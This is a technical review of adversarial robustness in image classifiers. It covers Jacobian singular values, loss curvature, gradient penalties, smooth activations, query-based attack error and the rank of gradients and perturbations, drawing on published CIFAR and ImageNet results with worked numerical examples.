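The Jacobian, J, is a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual class scores. Its singular value decomposition gives perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, …, ordered by how much the network amplifies a small step along each one. These amplification factors are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The gradient of one score minus another is the difference of two rows of J, so its length is at most √2·σ₁. A network with small singular values must therefore have short score gradients.

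Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, derived a link between these singular values and adversarial training. Their argument runs as follows for Euclidean perturbations:

1. Take a network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. While the same units stay active, the network is exactly linear, so f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ, where f is the whole list of scores.
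2. Let the attacker maximise the distance between the old and new scores, ‖Jδ‖, over all δ of length at most ε. By the definition of σ₁, the maximum is εσ₁, and the best δ points along v₁.
3. Each PGD step on this objective multiplies the current direction by J (a forward pass) and then by the transpose of J (a backward pass). Repeating these two multiplications and rescaling is the power method, a standard way to find v₁.
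4. Training against this attacker therefore adds a penalty on σ₁ at each training image.

For example, suppose J stretches the first input direction by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. If the power method starts halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), the first round gives (0.99, 0.11) and the second gives (1.00, 0.01).

For other norms, the penalty applies to the corresponding operator norm, which is the largest output change per unit of input change. When input and output changes are both measured in the maximum norm, the operator norm equals the largest L1 norm among the gradients of the class scores.

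The equivalence is exact only if every input within the budget lies in one linear region, PGD uses an infinitely large step size, and the attacker maximises the distance between scores instead of the usual loss. Ordinary adversarial training meets none of these conditions. Roth and colleagues argue that the result holds approximately as long as J hardly changes within the budget, which they found to be true of adversarially trained networks. J changes more in a standard network, so the approximation is probably worst at the start of training.

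They tested the link on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer network, computing the Jacobian up to the last hidden layer for 200 test images and their adversarial versions. Adversarial training and a direct penalty on σ₁ at each image both greatly reduced the Jacobian's singular values, and they gave equally robust networks. A penalty on the weight matrices, which limits amplification everywhere in input space, had almost no effect on the singular values or on robustness.

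Adversarial perturbations had the highest cosine similarity with the leading singular vectors, and the similarity fell steadily for lower-ranked vectors. This held for standard and adversarially trained networks but not for a network with random weights. Each set of singular vectors comes from a single image, so the finding does not show whether other images have the same ones.

Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training enlarged the linear regions around test images, but not around points drawn at random from the whole input space. This fits the finding of Salvatore and colleagues that starting from uniform noise and following the gradients often produces no recognisable object.

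Later methods use the same idea. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the Euclidean length of the longest row of J and reports better results than with three older Jacobian penalties. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the PGD search with an estimate of the most amplified directions, based on the pattern of active units. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) suggests that robustness may depend on both the size of the singular values and how evenly they are distributed, but its evidence comes from separate layers, not the whole network.

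### Lower curvature makes simple attacks nearly as good as complex ones

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured curvature before and after adversarial training. They took ResNet-18 networks that had trained normally and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 or 10 through SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They then estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian at 100 test images by comparing gradients a short distance apart:

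Hz ≈ [∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)]/h

The distance h has to be large enough to cross the boundaries between linear regions, because a ReLU network's scores have no curvature inside a region. Only a few eigenvalues were large in the original networks, and fine-tuning made those much smaller.

If the loss is nearly straight, the gradient at the original image remains a good guide throughout the budget, and recomputing it gains little. The percentages of CIFAR-10 images that the network still classified correctly at a maximum-norm budget of 4/255 bear this out:

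| Attack | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| DeepFool | 11.0 | 57.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5 | 57.2 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2 | 56.9 |

Going from one step to twenty broke another 37.8% of images for the original network, but only 4.1% for the fine-tuned one.

Lower curvature also puts the decision boundary further away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated the loss by a quadratic and proved that the shortest Euclidean perturbation that changes the prediction has length at least

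(‖g‖/κ) × (√(1 + 2κm/‖g‖²) − 1)

where m is how far the loss must rise and κ is the largest positive eigenvalue. As κ approaches zero, this becomes the familiar m/‖g‖. With m and ‖g‖ both equal to 1, the bound is 1 when κ is close to 0, 0.5 when κ is 4, and 0.33 when κ is 12. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature.

Their networks came close to that condition. The cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The loss function may account for part of the increase. In a linear two-class model, the logarithmic loss curves only along the gradient, so a network that becomes more linear should show a higher cosine.

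Not every form of adversarial training produces smooth gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the one-step attack at 8/255 and tracked the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. Around epoch 23, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% because the loss now curved so sharply that the single step went in the wrong direction.

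In a much smaller network that collapsed in the same way, the damage was traced to one filter that detected edges and amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. A penalty on the angle between nearby gradients prevented the collapse in the larger network.

### Separating short gradients from low curvature

Adversarial training both shrinks the gradient and makes the loss more linear, so we cannot tell which change makes the model robust by comparing it with standard training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to find out using CURE, which penalizes the squared change in the gradient over a short step. After 20 passes of fine-tuning with CURE, a ResNet-18 kept 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0% for standard training. They concluded that low curvature causes the robustness rather than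 being a by-product of it.

Srinivas and colleagues have results that complicate this. They designed networks with low curvature, using an activation function of adjustable sharpness and limits on how much each layer can amplify its input. They also trained networks with a penalty on the length of the gradient, with both measures together, and with CURE. All were ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, with between 76% and 78% accuracy on unmodified images. The last two columns give the percentage accuracy under PGD at Euclidean budgets of 0.1 and 0.2:

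| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6 | 16.1 |
| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7 | 17.7 |
| Gradient-length penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1 | 38.1 |
| Both | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4 | 42.7 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7 | 45.0 |

The low-curvature network had about as little curvature, relative to its gradient's length, as the adversarially trained one, but was hardly more robust than the standard network. The gradient-length penalty recovered most of the robustness of adversarial training, so at these small budgets most of that robustness comes from a shorter gradient. CURE also more than halved the gradient's length, so its success doesn't show that reducing curvature alone makes a network robust.

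Curvature matters more as the perturbation budget grows, as one would expect of a term that grows with the square of the perturbation. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty gained 0.8 percentage points at a budget of 0.05 and 4.6 points at 0.2.

The gradient penalty also lowered curvature, although it contained no second derivatives. Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that it did so because one of the two parts of the loss's Hessian depends on the gradients of the scores and shrinks with them. The other part comes from the curvature of the network itself.

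### Penalising the gradient on clean images

Roth and colleagues argued that penalising the input gradient could not protect a network against many-step attacks, because one gradient is only one round of the power method. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that it protects some networks almost as well as adversarial training does. To first order, the worst loss within a maximum-norm budget is L + ε‖g‖₁, so they trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet to minimise a weighted version of this sum:

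0.8 × L + 1.2 × ε‖g‖₁, with ε = 4/255

(They also rescaled ε to match the network's normalised pixel values.) The network saw only unmodified images. The table compares it with standard and adversarial training, with accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Training | Unmodified images (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Local linearity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19 | 0.00 | 28.7 | about 10,000 | 3.55 × 10⁻³ |
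| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 51.58 | 0.31 | 2.15 | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 56.16 | 0.31 | 2.17 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with about 63% of the computing time per batch. At a budget of 1/255, the difference was only 0.42 percentage points. Gradient masking does not seem to explain the result. Doubling the number of iterations in AutoAttack's other components succeeded on only another 0.02% of images, and adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained model were less effective than direct attacks.

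Both robust models had over a thousand times less normalised curvature than the standard model. These averages are rough because the standard model's curvature had a standard deviation across images of ten times the mean, but the whole distribution shifted down by a similar factor. On CIFAR-100 the drop was only about fourfold, perhaps because Srinivas and colleagues used a much weaker form of adversarial training.

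The local linearity error is less informative here. Dividing a model's loss by 93, the ratio of the two gradient lengths, would alone cut this squared error about 8,600-fold, but the measured cut was about 430-fold. A standard model's steep slopes may reverse within a tiny distance, so its loss changes less across the box than it would if the slope at the centre continued.

On clean images, the two robust models have almost the same gradient length and curvature, yet the model trained on perturbed images is 4.6 percentage points more robust than the one trained with a gradient penalty on clean images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that gradient length and curvature rose faster in the penalty-trained model as they moved from 1,000 clean images towards adversarial ones. Training on perturbed images evidently controls the gradient farther from the clean images than the penalty does.

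Even in the adversarially trained model, the loss and gradient rose considerably along the way. A normalised curvature of about 2 is low only for short steps. On a 224×224 colour image, a perturbation that changes every value by 4/255 has a Euclidean length of about 6. Over that distance, this curvature would allow the gradient to change by many times its own length in the worst direction.

### The role of smooth activations

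Earlier attempts to penalise gradients on ImageNet had done poorly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues put this down mainly to ReLU units. To minimise a gradient penalty, the training software has to differentiate the gradient, but a ReLU network's score gradients are constant within each linear region and jump at its edges. The derivative gives no warning of the jumps. GELU and SiLU units have nearly the same shape as ReLU but without the kink. Swin Transformers use smooth units already, so the researchers swapped the units in a ResNet-50 and trained each version both ways. AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 was:

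| Activation | Gradient penalty (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.82 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 30.00 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 30.58 | 33.40 |

Removing the kink in ReLU improved results by over 23 percentage points for the gradient penalty but by less than 2 for adversarial training, which only has to differentiate the loss at perturbed images. The penalty also needed an adaptive optimizer and a low initial learning rate, so ReLU may not have been the only reason for the earlier failures.

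The smoothest activation function doesn't necessarily give the most robust network. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained CIFAR networks with activation functions of adjustable sharpness. Robustness peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell on either side. They explain the upper limit by the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights rather than its input pixels, so their result doesn't show how smooth the input gradients were.

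### Grain

Most evidence about how grainy these gradients are consists of pictures, but two failed versions of the edge experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give more specific evidence. The version that worked aligned the gradient of a class score with the image's edges. They had first tried the gradient of the loss, but training did not converge. They had also tried the gradient's absolute values. That network learned to match the edges but gained no robustness, because its gradient flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel. Large gradient entries in the right places are evidently not enough for robustness if the gradient stays grainy.

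Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, estimated robustness by comparing an edge map of each image with an edge map of its gradient. They used the resulting score to rank 38 vision models within four groups. The ranking agreed with the one from actual attacks for 83.72% of pairs of models, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Shuffling the gradient's entries kept their values the same but greatly reduced the agreement, so the arrangement of a gradient carries information that its length does not. They acknowledge that there is no general theory connecting this kind of alignment to robustness.

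Gradients that vary less between neighbouring pixels should help an attacker who changes those pixels together, as Square Attack does. If 25 neighbouring gradient entries have the same size and sign, shifting all 25 pixels equally changes the score 25 times as much as shifting one. If the entries have the same size but random signs, the same shift typically changes the score only five times as much.

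### What smoothness and size do to a query

The error in a finite-difference reading comes from a Taylor expansion. Let f be the score difference, now with g and H as its gradient and Hessian, and let u be a probe direction of length 1. Then

f(x + μu) = f(x) + μ(g·u) + (μ²/2)(uᵀHu) + …

Subtracting f(x) and dividing by μ gives the attacker's reading:

[f(x + μu) − f(x)]/μ = g·u + (μ/2)(uᵀHu) + …

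The first term is the slope the attacker wants, and the second is an error of at most μκ/2, so lower curvature makes each estimate more accurate.

Now suppose that rounding or deliberate noise puts each returned score off by up to η. The two scores in the reading then add an error of up to 2η/μ, for a total of at most

μκ/2 + 2η/μ

A smaller step reduces the curvature error but magnifies the rounding error. The best compromise is μ = 2√(η/κ), which leaves an error of 2√(ηκ). The slope in a random direction is typically about ‖g‖/√d, so the error as a share of the signal is

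2√(dηC/‖g‖)

Adversarial training helps the attacker by lowering C but also hinders them by shortening the gradient g. The published figures are for the loss instead of the score difference, so they give only a rough idea of the net effect. On CIFAR-100, C/‖g‖ fell from 13.8 to 8.0, which would reduce the relative error by about a quarter. On ImageNet, the ratio fell about fiftyfold, which would reduce the error about sevenfold.

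A numerical example shows both effects. Along one probe direction, let a steep, curved model have the score 0.3 + t + 50t², and a shallow, straighter one 0.3 + 0.01t + 0.005t², where t is the distance from the image. The true slopes at t = 0 are 1 and 0.01. The table shows the attacker's readings with exact scores and with scores rounded to three decimal places:

| Step | Steep, exact | Steep, rounded | Shallow, exact | Shallow, rounded |
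|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.0101 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.0105 | 0.0100 |

The attacker gets a good reading of the shallow model at every step size when scores are exact, but only at the longest step when they are rounded, because the two shorter steps then give no information. The longest step is useless on the steep model but works well on the shallow one because its curvature is low. Rounding also makes the gradient's length matter by itself, not only relative to the margin, because dividing all scores by ten hides more of the slopes below the last decimal place.

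When a service returns exact scores, low curvature has a limited effect on the number of queries, because the attacker can make the curvature error negligible on any model by taking a tiny step. The attacker could also cancel the curvature term by probing along both u and −u, which takes two queries per direction instead of one. Low curvature makes the second query unnecessary, which reduces the number of queries by at most a factor of about two. The attacker still has to try enough directions, however accurate each measurement is.

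Low curvature also helps attacks with several steps, because each gradient estimate stays valid for longer and the attacker can reuse it instead of using queries to estimate a new one. It helps random search too. The joint effect of two changes a and b is g·a + g·b plus curvature terms, including the cross term aᵀHb. When curvature is low, this cross term is small, so a change that helped when the attacker accepted it will usually still help after later changes.

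Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a larger CURE network with SPSA, which estimates gradients from random probes. The network kept 44.5% accuracy, close to the 41.1% it kept under PGD, which uses the true gradients. The estimated gradients were therefore good enough for SPSA to find most of the adversarial examples that PGD found, though the test does not show how many queries a limited attacker would need.

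By this reasoning, score-based attacks should need fewer queries when gradients are smoother, except where the scores are too coarse to show a shallow slope. Square Attack's much lower success against adversarially trained models must therefore have another cause, such as a decision boundary that is further away or gradient directions that are harder to guess.

Label-only attacks may be different, because they follow the decision boundary instead of measuring slopes. Liu and colleagues estimated curvature during their label-only attack from the largest eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian. Their attack passed through regions of higher curvature than an older method did and shrank its perturbations faster, especially early on. They attribute the speed to the curvature. If they are right, a flatter boundary would remove an advantage this kind of attack has on standard models.

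## Do these gradients have lower or higher rank, and do different images share directions?

Low curvature keeps a gradient estimate useful for longer on one image, but it doesn't tell an attacker whether anything learned on that image will help on the next. That depends on whether different images have similar gradient directions. Papers usually discuss this in terms of rank, the number of independent directions among the rows of a matrix. Several of them report that adversarial perturbations are "low-rank", but they apply the word to different matrices:

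- The Jacobian at one image has one row per class, so its rank is at most the number of classes. We can call this the Jacobian rank.
- One can lay out a single gradient or perturbation as a grid of pixels, with one matrix per colour channel. The rank of that grid, its pixel rank, is at most the height or width of the image.
- Stacking the gradients of many images, one per row, gives a matrix with d columns. Its rank, the stacked rank, is low only if the images share directions.

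These numbers can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, two models might each classify 2-by-2-pixel images into two classes, with the score difference as the only output. In model A, the gradient is nonzero at only one pixel, which is different for each of four images. In model B, the gradient for every image is 1 at the top left and bottom right pixels and 0 elsewhere.

| | Model A | Model B |
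|---|---|---|
| Jacobian rank | 1 | 1 |
| Pixel rank of each gradient | 1 | 2 |
| Stacked rank over four images | 4 | 1 |

Model B's gradient is the same for every image, so an attacker who learns it on one image knows it for all of them. Model A has the lower pixel rank, but learning its gradient on one image doesn't help the attacker with the next.

### Low rank at a single image

In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu and colleagues prove a statement about the Jacobian rank. Let w be the gradient of the runner-up class's score minus the correct class's score, and let m be the margin. If the model is locally linear, the prediction changes once w·δ reaches m. The shortest perturbation that achieves this is

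δ = (m/‖w‖²) w

Since w is the difference of two rows of the Jacobian, δ lies in the span of the rows. For an ImageNet model with 224-by-224 colour images, that span has at most 1,000 dimensions out of 150,528.

The proof uses only the number of classes and the number of pixels, so the bound is the same for standard and adversarially trained models. The bound also doesn't show whether different images share directions, because the Jacobian's rows change from image to image. On CIFAR-10, 308 images with ten unrelated rows each could span all 3,072 dimensions. The rows can change even within one attack, because each PGD step lies in the span of the rows at the current point, which may differ from the span at the original image.

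Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the Jacobian's singular values much smaller. But if the values all shrank by the same factor, the rank and the relative importance of the directions would stay the same.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, August 2026) finds an even smaller set of directions at each image. For a given input z, a ReLU layer has the same effect as subtracting z's component along one unit vector v, which points along the negative part of z. If z = (3, −4), for example, then v = (0, −1), and the subtraction leaves (3, 0). Each ReLU layer therefore supplies one direction, and multiplying it by the transposed weights of that layer and the earlier ones turns it into a direction in pixel space. Johnson and Rim rewrote the pooling layers of a small MNIST network as ReLU layers and obtained seven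 directions out of 784.

They attacked the network with AutoAttack, allowing perturbations up to a tenth of the image's Euclidean norm, and it misclassified 28.01% of images. When they removed the seven directions from each perturbation, only 9.20% of images were still misclassified, compared with 25.42% when they removed seven random directions. Perturbing images along the seven directions caused the network to misclassify 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random vectors.

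About two thirds of the successful attacks thus failed without these directions, but it doesn't follow that two thirds of each perturbation lay along them. Seven random directions contain, on average, less than 1% of a perturbation's squared length, yet removing them undid about one attack in eleven. Many of the adversarial examples must have been barely across the decision boundary, where a small loss is enough to undo them. (Clipping the pixel values after the removal may account for some of the failures too.)

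Two other limits matter more for whether different images share directions. The vector v depends on which units are active, so the seven directions are recomputed for every image. Johnson and Rim ran the removal test only on a network with standard training, so there is no comparison with an adversarially trained one.

### Perturbations as grids of pixels

Liu and colleagues also examined actual perturbations. They treated each colour channel of an image as a matrix and plotted the relative changes in its singular values after an attack, for 1,000 images. About 70% of the changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a dataset of bird species. The changes clustered more tightly around zero for an adversarially trained ImageNet model than for three standard ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that perturbations are intrinsically low-rank and that adversarial training makes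 models resist changes in sensitive directions.

It would be easy to read this as evidence that adversarially trained models have lower-rank gradients. But the plots show changes in the image's singular values, not the singular values of the perturbation, and the two can be very different. Take a tiny channel with 100 at the top left, 1 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, so that its singular values are 100 and 1:

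| Perturbation | Its pixel rank | New singular values | Relative changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 at the top left | 1 | 101 and 1 | 1% and 0% |
| Add 1 at the bottom right | 1 | 100 and 2 | 0% and 100% |
| Add 1 at both other corners | 2 | 100.01 and 0.99 | 0.01% and −1% |

The first two perturbations have the same size and rank, but the first causes much smaller relative changes because it falls on the image's largest singular value. The third is bigger than either and has full rank, but its relative changes are about as small as the first's. In photographs, the largest singular values mostly describe broad, smooth areas. A model with smoother perturbations would therefore produce relative changes clustered more tightly around zero, even if the perturbations' rank were no lower. The models also differed in architecture. The adversarially trained one was a WideResNet-50, while the standard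 ones were a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet and a Vision Transformer.

A more direct test is to limit the pixel rank and check whether the attack still works. Liu and colleagues kept only the top 20% of singular values in perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. The median Euclidean norm of the perturbations rose only from 2.27 to 2.44.

Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024), in *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, built the limit into the attack itself. They wrote each channel of the perturbation as the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one, and ran gradient steps on the two factors. They compared this with ordinary PGD on 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using ten steps and Euclidean budgets of 0.5 and 0.25. For each dataset they attacked one standard model and four adversarially trained ones. The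 table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the low-rank attack starting from a one-step gradient attack on the same model:

| Model | Rank 10% of maximum | Rank 50% of maximum | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, least robust of four | 74.7 | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust of four | 88.3 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet, standard | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
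| ImageNet, least robust of four | 34.7 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
| ImageNet, most robust of four | 69.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 |

Limiting the rank to 10% of the maximum weakened the attack by 1.7 to 4.9 percentage points on the eight adversarially trained models, 5.2 points on the standard CIFAR-10 model and 1.1 points on the standard ImageNet model. So low pixel rank works nearly as well as full rank on both kinds of model. We can't tell which kind the limit affects more, because almost any sensible attack succeeds against the standard models at these budgets. A smaller budget for the standard models would have given a better comparison.

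Savostianova and colleagues also measured the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of ordinary PGD perturbations and found it smaller on adversarially trained models. This is better evidence of a difference in pixel rank, because at a fixed Euclidean norm, a smaller nuclear norm means that fewer singular values dominate. In a 32-by-32 channel, for example, a perturbation of Euclidean norm 0.5 has a nuclear norm of 0.5 if it has rank one and 2.83 if all 32 singular values are equal.

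When both attacks had the same nuclear norm instead, the low-rank attack was much stronger. At 10% rank, it reduced the accuracy of the least robust adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model to 50.8%, compared with 69.8% for ordinary PGD. This comparison favors the low-rank attack, because a low-rank perturbation with the same nuclear norm has a larger Euclidean norm.

*A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) reports that standard networks are sensitive to higher-rank features of an image and that adversarial training shifts them towards low-rank ones. In one example, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 made better predictions than a standard one on a photograph reduced to rank 10.

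The evidence therefore favours lower pixel rank after adversarial training, but a limit on pixel rank does not give the attacker a small space to search. A 224-by-224 matrix with a rank of 45, about 20% of the maximum, has 18,135 free parameters, or 36% as many as an unrestricted matrix. Low-rank matrices also don't form a subspace, since adding two rank-one matrices usually gives a matrix of rank two. Each image could have a rank-one perturbation while the perturbations for all the images together spanned the whole pixel space, as in model A.

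### Measuring what images share

To measure sharing, we first divide each image's gradient by its length, giving a unit vector η = g/‖g‖, and then average the outer products over the images:

M = average of ηηᵀ

M is the d-by-d matrix whose (i, j) entry is the average of ηᵢηⱼ. Its eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … are perpendicular directions in pixel space. The eigenvalue λₖ is the average of (η·eₖ)², the share of the squared gradient length that lies along eₖ. The eigenvalues add up to one, and we list them from largest to smallest.

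Suppose an attacker searches only the span of the first n eigenvectors. The captured fraction, ρ, is the length of the gradient's projection onto that subspace divided by the gradient's full length. For a single image, ρ² is the sum of (η·eₖ)² over the n eigenvectors, so averaging over images gives

mean of ρ² = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

No other n-dimensional subspace has a higher mean ρ². A subspace is shared if n is small and its mean ρ² is close to one.

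An effective rank summarises the whole list in one number. The participation ratio is

1/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

It equals k if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. An alternative, due to Roy and Vetterli, is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ λₖ log λₖ), which gives more weight to small eigenvalues. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) applies it to a network's weights and features, and notes that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. The table compares a concentrated spectrum with a flat one:

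| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Entropy-based rank | Mean ρ², n = 1 | Mean ρ², n = 2 | Mean ρ², n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.92 | 2.56 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Both spectra have an ordinary rank of 4. In the first, a single direction captures 70% of the squared length, so ρ is typically about √0.7, or 0.84. Its participation ratio is 1.92, but the top two directions still miss 20% of the squared length.

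These are averages, and a good average can hide images on which the subspace is useless. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, give a guarantee for individual images. If the top n eigenvalues add up to s, then for any a below √s, the share of images with ρ of at least a is no less than

1 − (1 − s)/(1 − a²)

With s = 0.7 and a = 0.5, at least 60% of images have a ρ of 0.5 or more. A random subspace of n dimensions has a ρ of about √(n/d), which is the baseline a shared subspace has to exceed.

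For ImageNet, M would have tens of billions of entries, but one can find its eigenvalues without computing it. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (2019) stacks the gradients as columns of a matrix and takes its singular value decomposition. The squared singular values, divided by the number of images, are the eigenvalues of M. The participation ratio is even easier to compute, because the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average squared cosine similarity over all pairs of gradients, including each gradient paired with itself.

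Because of those self-pairings, the participation ratio can't exceed the number of images. A thousand unrelated gradients on CIFAR-10 would give a ratio of about 755 instead of 3,072. Two models' ratios are therefore comparable only if both come from the same number of images.

Scaling the gradients to unit length also matters, because otherwise a few images with long gradients can dominate the average. In an adversarially trained model, images that are easy to attack tend to have much longer loss gradients than the rest, so they would largely determine the result. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) uses the unscaled version, called the average gradient outer product, which is well suited to finding the inputs a function depends on most.

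The gradients and the images vary in different directions. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* gives the example f(x) = x₁ − x₂ − 1 with points spread evenly over a square. The gradient is (1, −1) everywhere. The leading principal component of the data, computed without subtracting the mean, points along (1, 1), and moving in that direction doesn't change f.

### Stacked gradients on MNIST point both ways

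The idea of a shared subspace comes from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which reported single perturbations that each fooled a network on most natural images. To explain them, the researchers collected the normals to the decision boundary near many images. Each normal is the unit gradient of a score difference at the boundary. The singular values of the stacked normals fell quickly, while those of random vectors fell slowly. The researchers concluded that a subspace of far fewer than d dimensions contains most of the normals. The network had standard training, so this experiment does not show whether adversarial training changes the result.

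Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, come closest to testing that. They stacked one-step adversarial perturbations for some MNIST test images into a matrix, computed its singular vectors, and tried random vectors from the span of the first five on other test images. For a standard network, the singular values again fell quickly, and the random vectors fooled it on 36% of images on average. For an adversarially trained network, the singular values fell more slowly, and the random vectors fooled it on only 1.7%. They concluded that the perturbations for adversarially trained models don't share directions.

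The difference in fooling rates is weak evidence, because an adversarially trained network resists perturbations of every kind. A larger distance to the decision boundary could reduce the fooling rate from 36% to 1.7% even if the directions were arranged in the same way. Separating the two effects would require comparing shared directions with random ones on the adversarially trained network.

The slower fall of the singular values doesn't have that problem, but the stack contained the signs of the gradients, so the smallest entries counted as much as the largest. Suppose the gradient for every image has 10 as its first entry and random values of ±0.01 in the other 783. The gradients are almost identical, because 99.9% of their squared length is in one shared direction. But only one of the 784 signs is the same for every image, so the stack of signs would look nearly random. If adversarial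 training concentrates the gradient in fewer entries, as it does in Tsipras and colleagues' linear model, it could make the singular values of the signs fall more slowly even if the gradients of different images had more in common.

Gupta and colleagues also report a result that doesn't depend on how the singular values fall. They found points on the boundary between pairs of digit classes and fitted a flat surface to each pair's points. If one flat surface separates two classes, every image near it has the same gradient direction. The fit was good (an R² of at least 0.9) for 38 of 81 pairs in the standard network and for none in the adversarially trained network, where most R² values were close to zero.

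This result can be consistent with the lower curvature of adversarially trained networks, because curvature is a local property. The boundary could be nearly flat around each image and still face different directions around different images. The result supports the idea that images share fewer gradient directions after adversarial training. However, one-step attacks succeed less often on an adversarially trained network, so they probably supplied fewer points to fit.

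Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, found evidence for the opposite change. Bell projected the MNIST images onto 28 principal components, so that every image lay exactly in one known subspace, and trained fully connected networks with and without adversarial examples. Bell then measured the captured fraction ρ, the cosine between each gradient and its projection onto the subspace. It was higher for the adversarially trained network, so the same 28 directions contained more of its gradients.

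The artificial dataset helps to explain why. In plain gradient descent, each update to the first layer's weights is a combination of the training images, so training on unmodified images can't change the weights' components outside the 28-dimensional subspace. Those components keep their random initial values and contribute to the gradient, as w₂ did in the earlier two-dimensional example. Adversarial examples lie partly outside the subspace, so training on them can reduce those components. The same may happen approximately with ordinary photographs, which never fit a flat subspace exactly.

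Bell's measurement also doesn't show which network has the lower effective rank, because the 28 directions came from the images, and the standard network's gradients might share another 28 directions that nobody looked for. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) adds to the uncertainty. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing), the principal components of the images were less aligned with the weights of adversarially trained networks than with those of standard ones. However, that study used the original images and a special architecture, and examined weights instead of gradients.

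In another experiment, Bell trained a network with a penalty on ‖g‖/‖Pg‖, where Pg is the projection of g onto the 28 directions. Its gradients lay more within the subspace than the standard network's, but it was only slightly more robust, and adversarial training helped much more. Putting the gradients into a common subspace evidently neither makes a model fragile nor gives it most of the robustness that adversarial training does.

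### Frequency bands as shared subspaces

On larger images, the best evidence comes from subspaces that researchers fixed in advance. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from uniform brightness at the lowest frequency to pixel-by-pixel alternation at the highest. The patterns are perpendicular and the same for every image, so any band of frequencies spans a subspace shared by all images. If n low-frequency patterns account for 80% of the unit gradients' squared length on average, the top n eigenvalues of M add up to at least 0.8.

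*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) averaged the DCT of input gradients over validation images during PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, standard models' gradients were strongest at high frequencies, and adversarial training moved them towards low frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version with 64-by-64-pixel images, standard models' gradients were strongest at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated them further.

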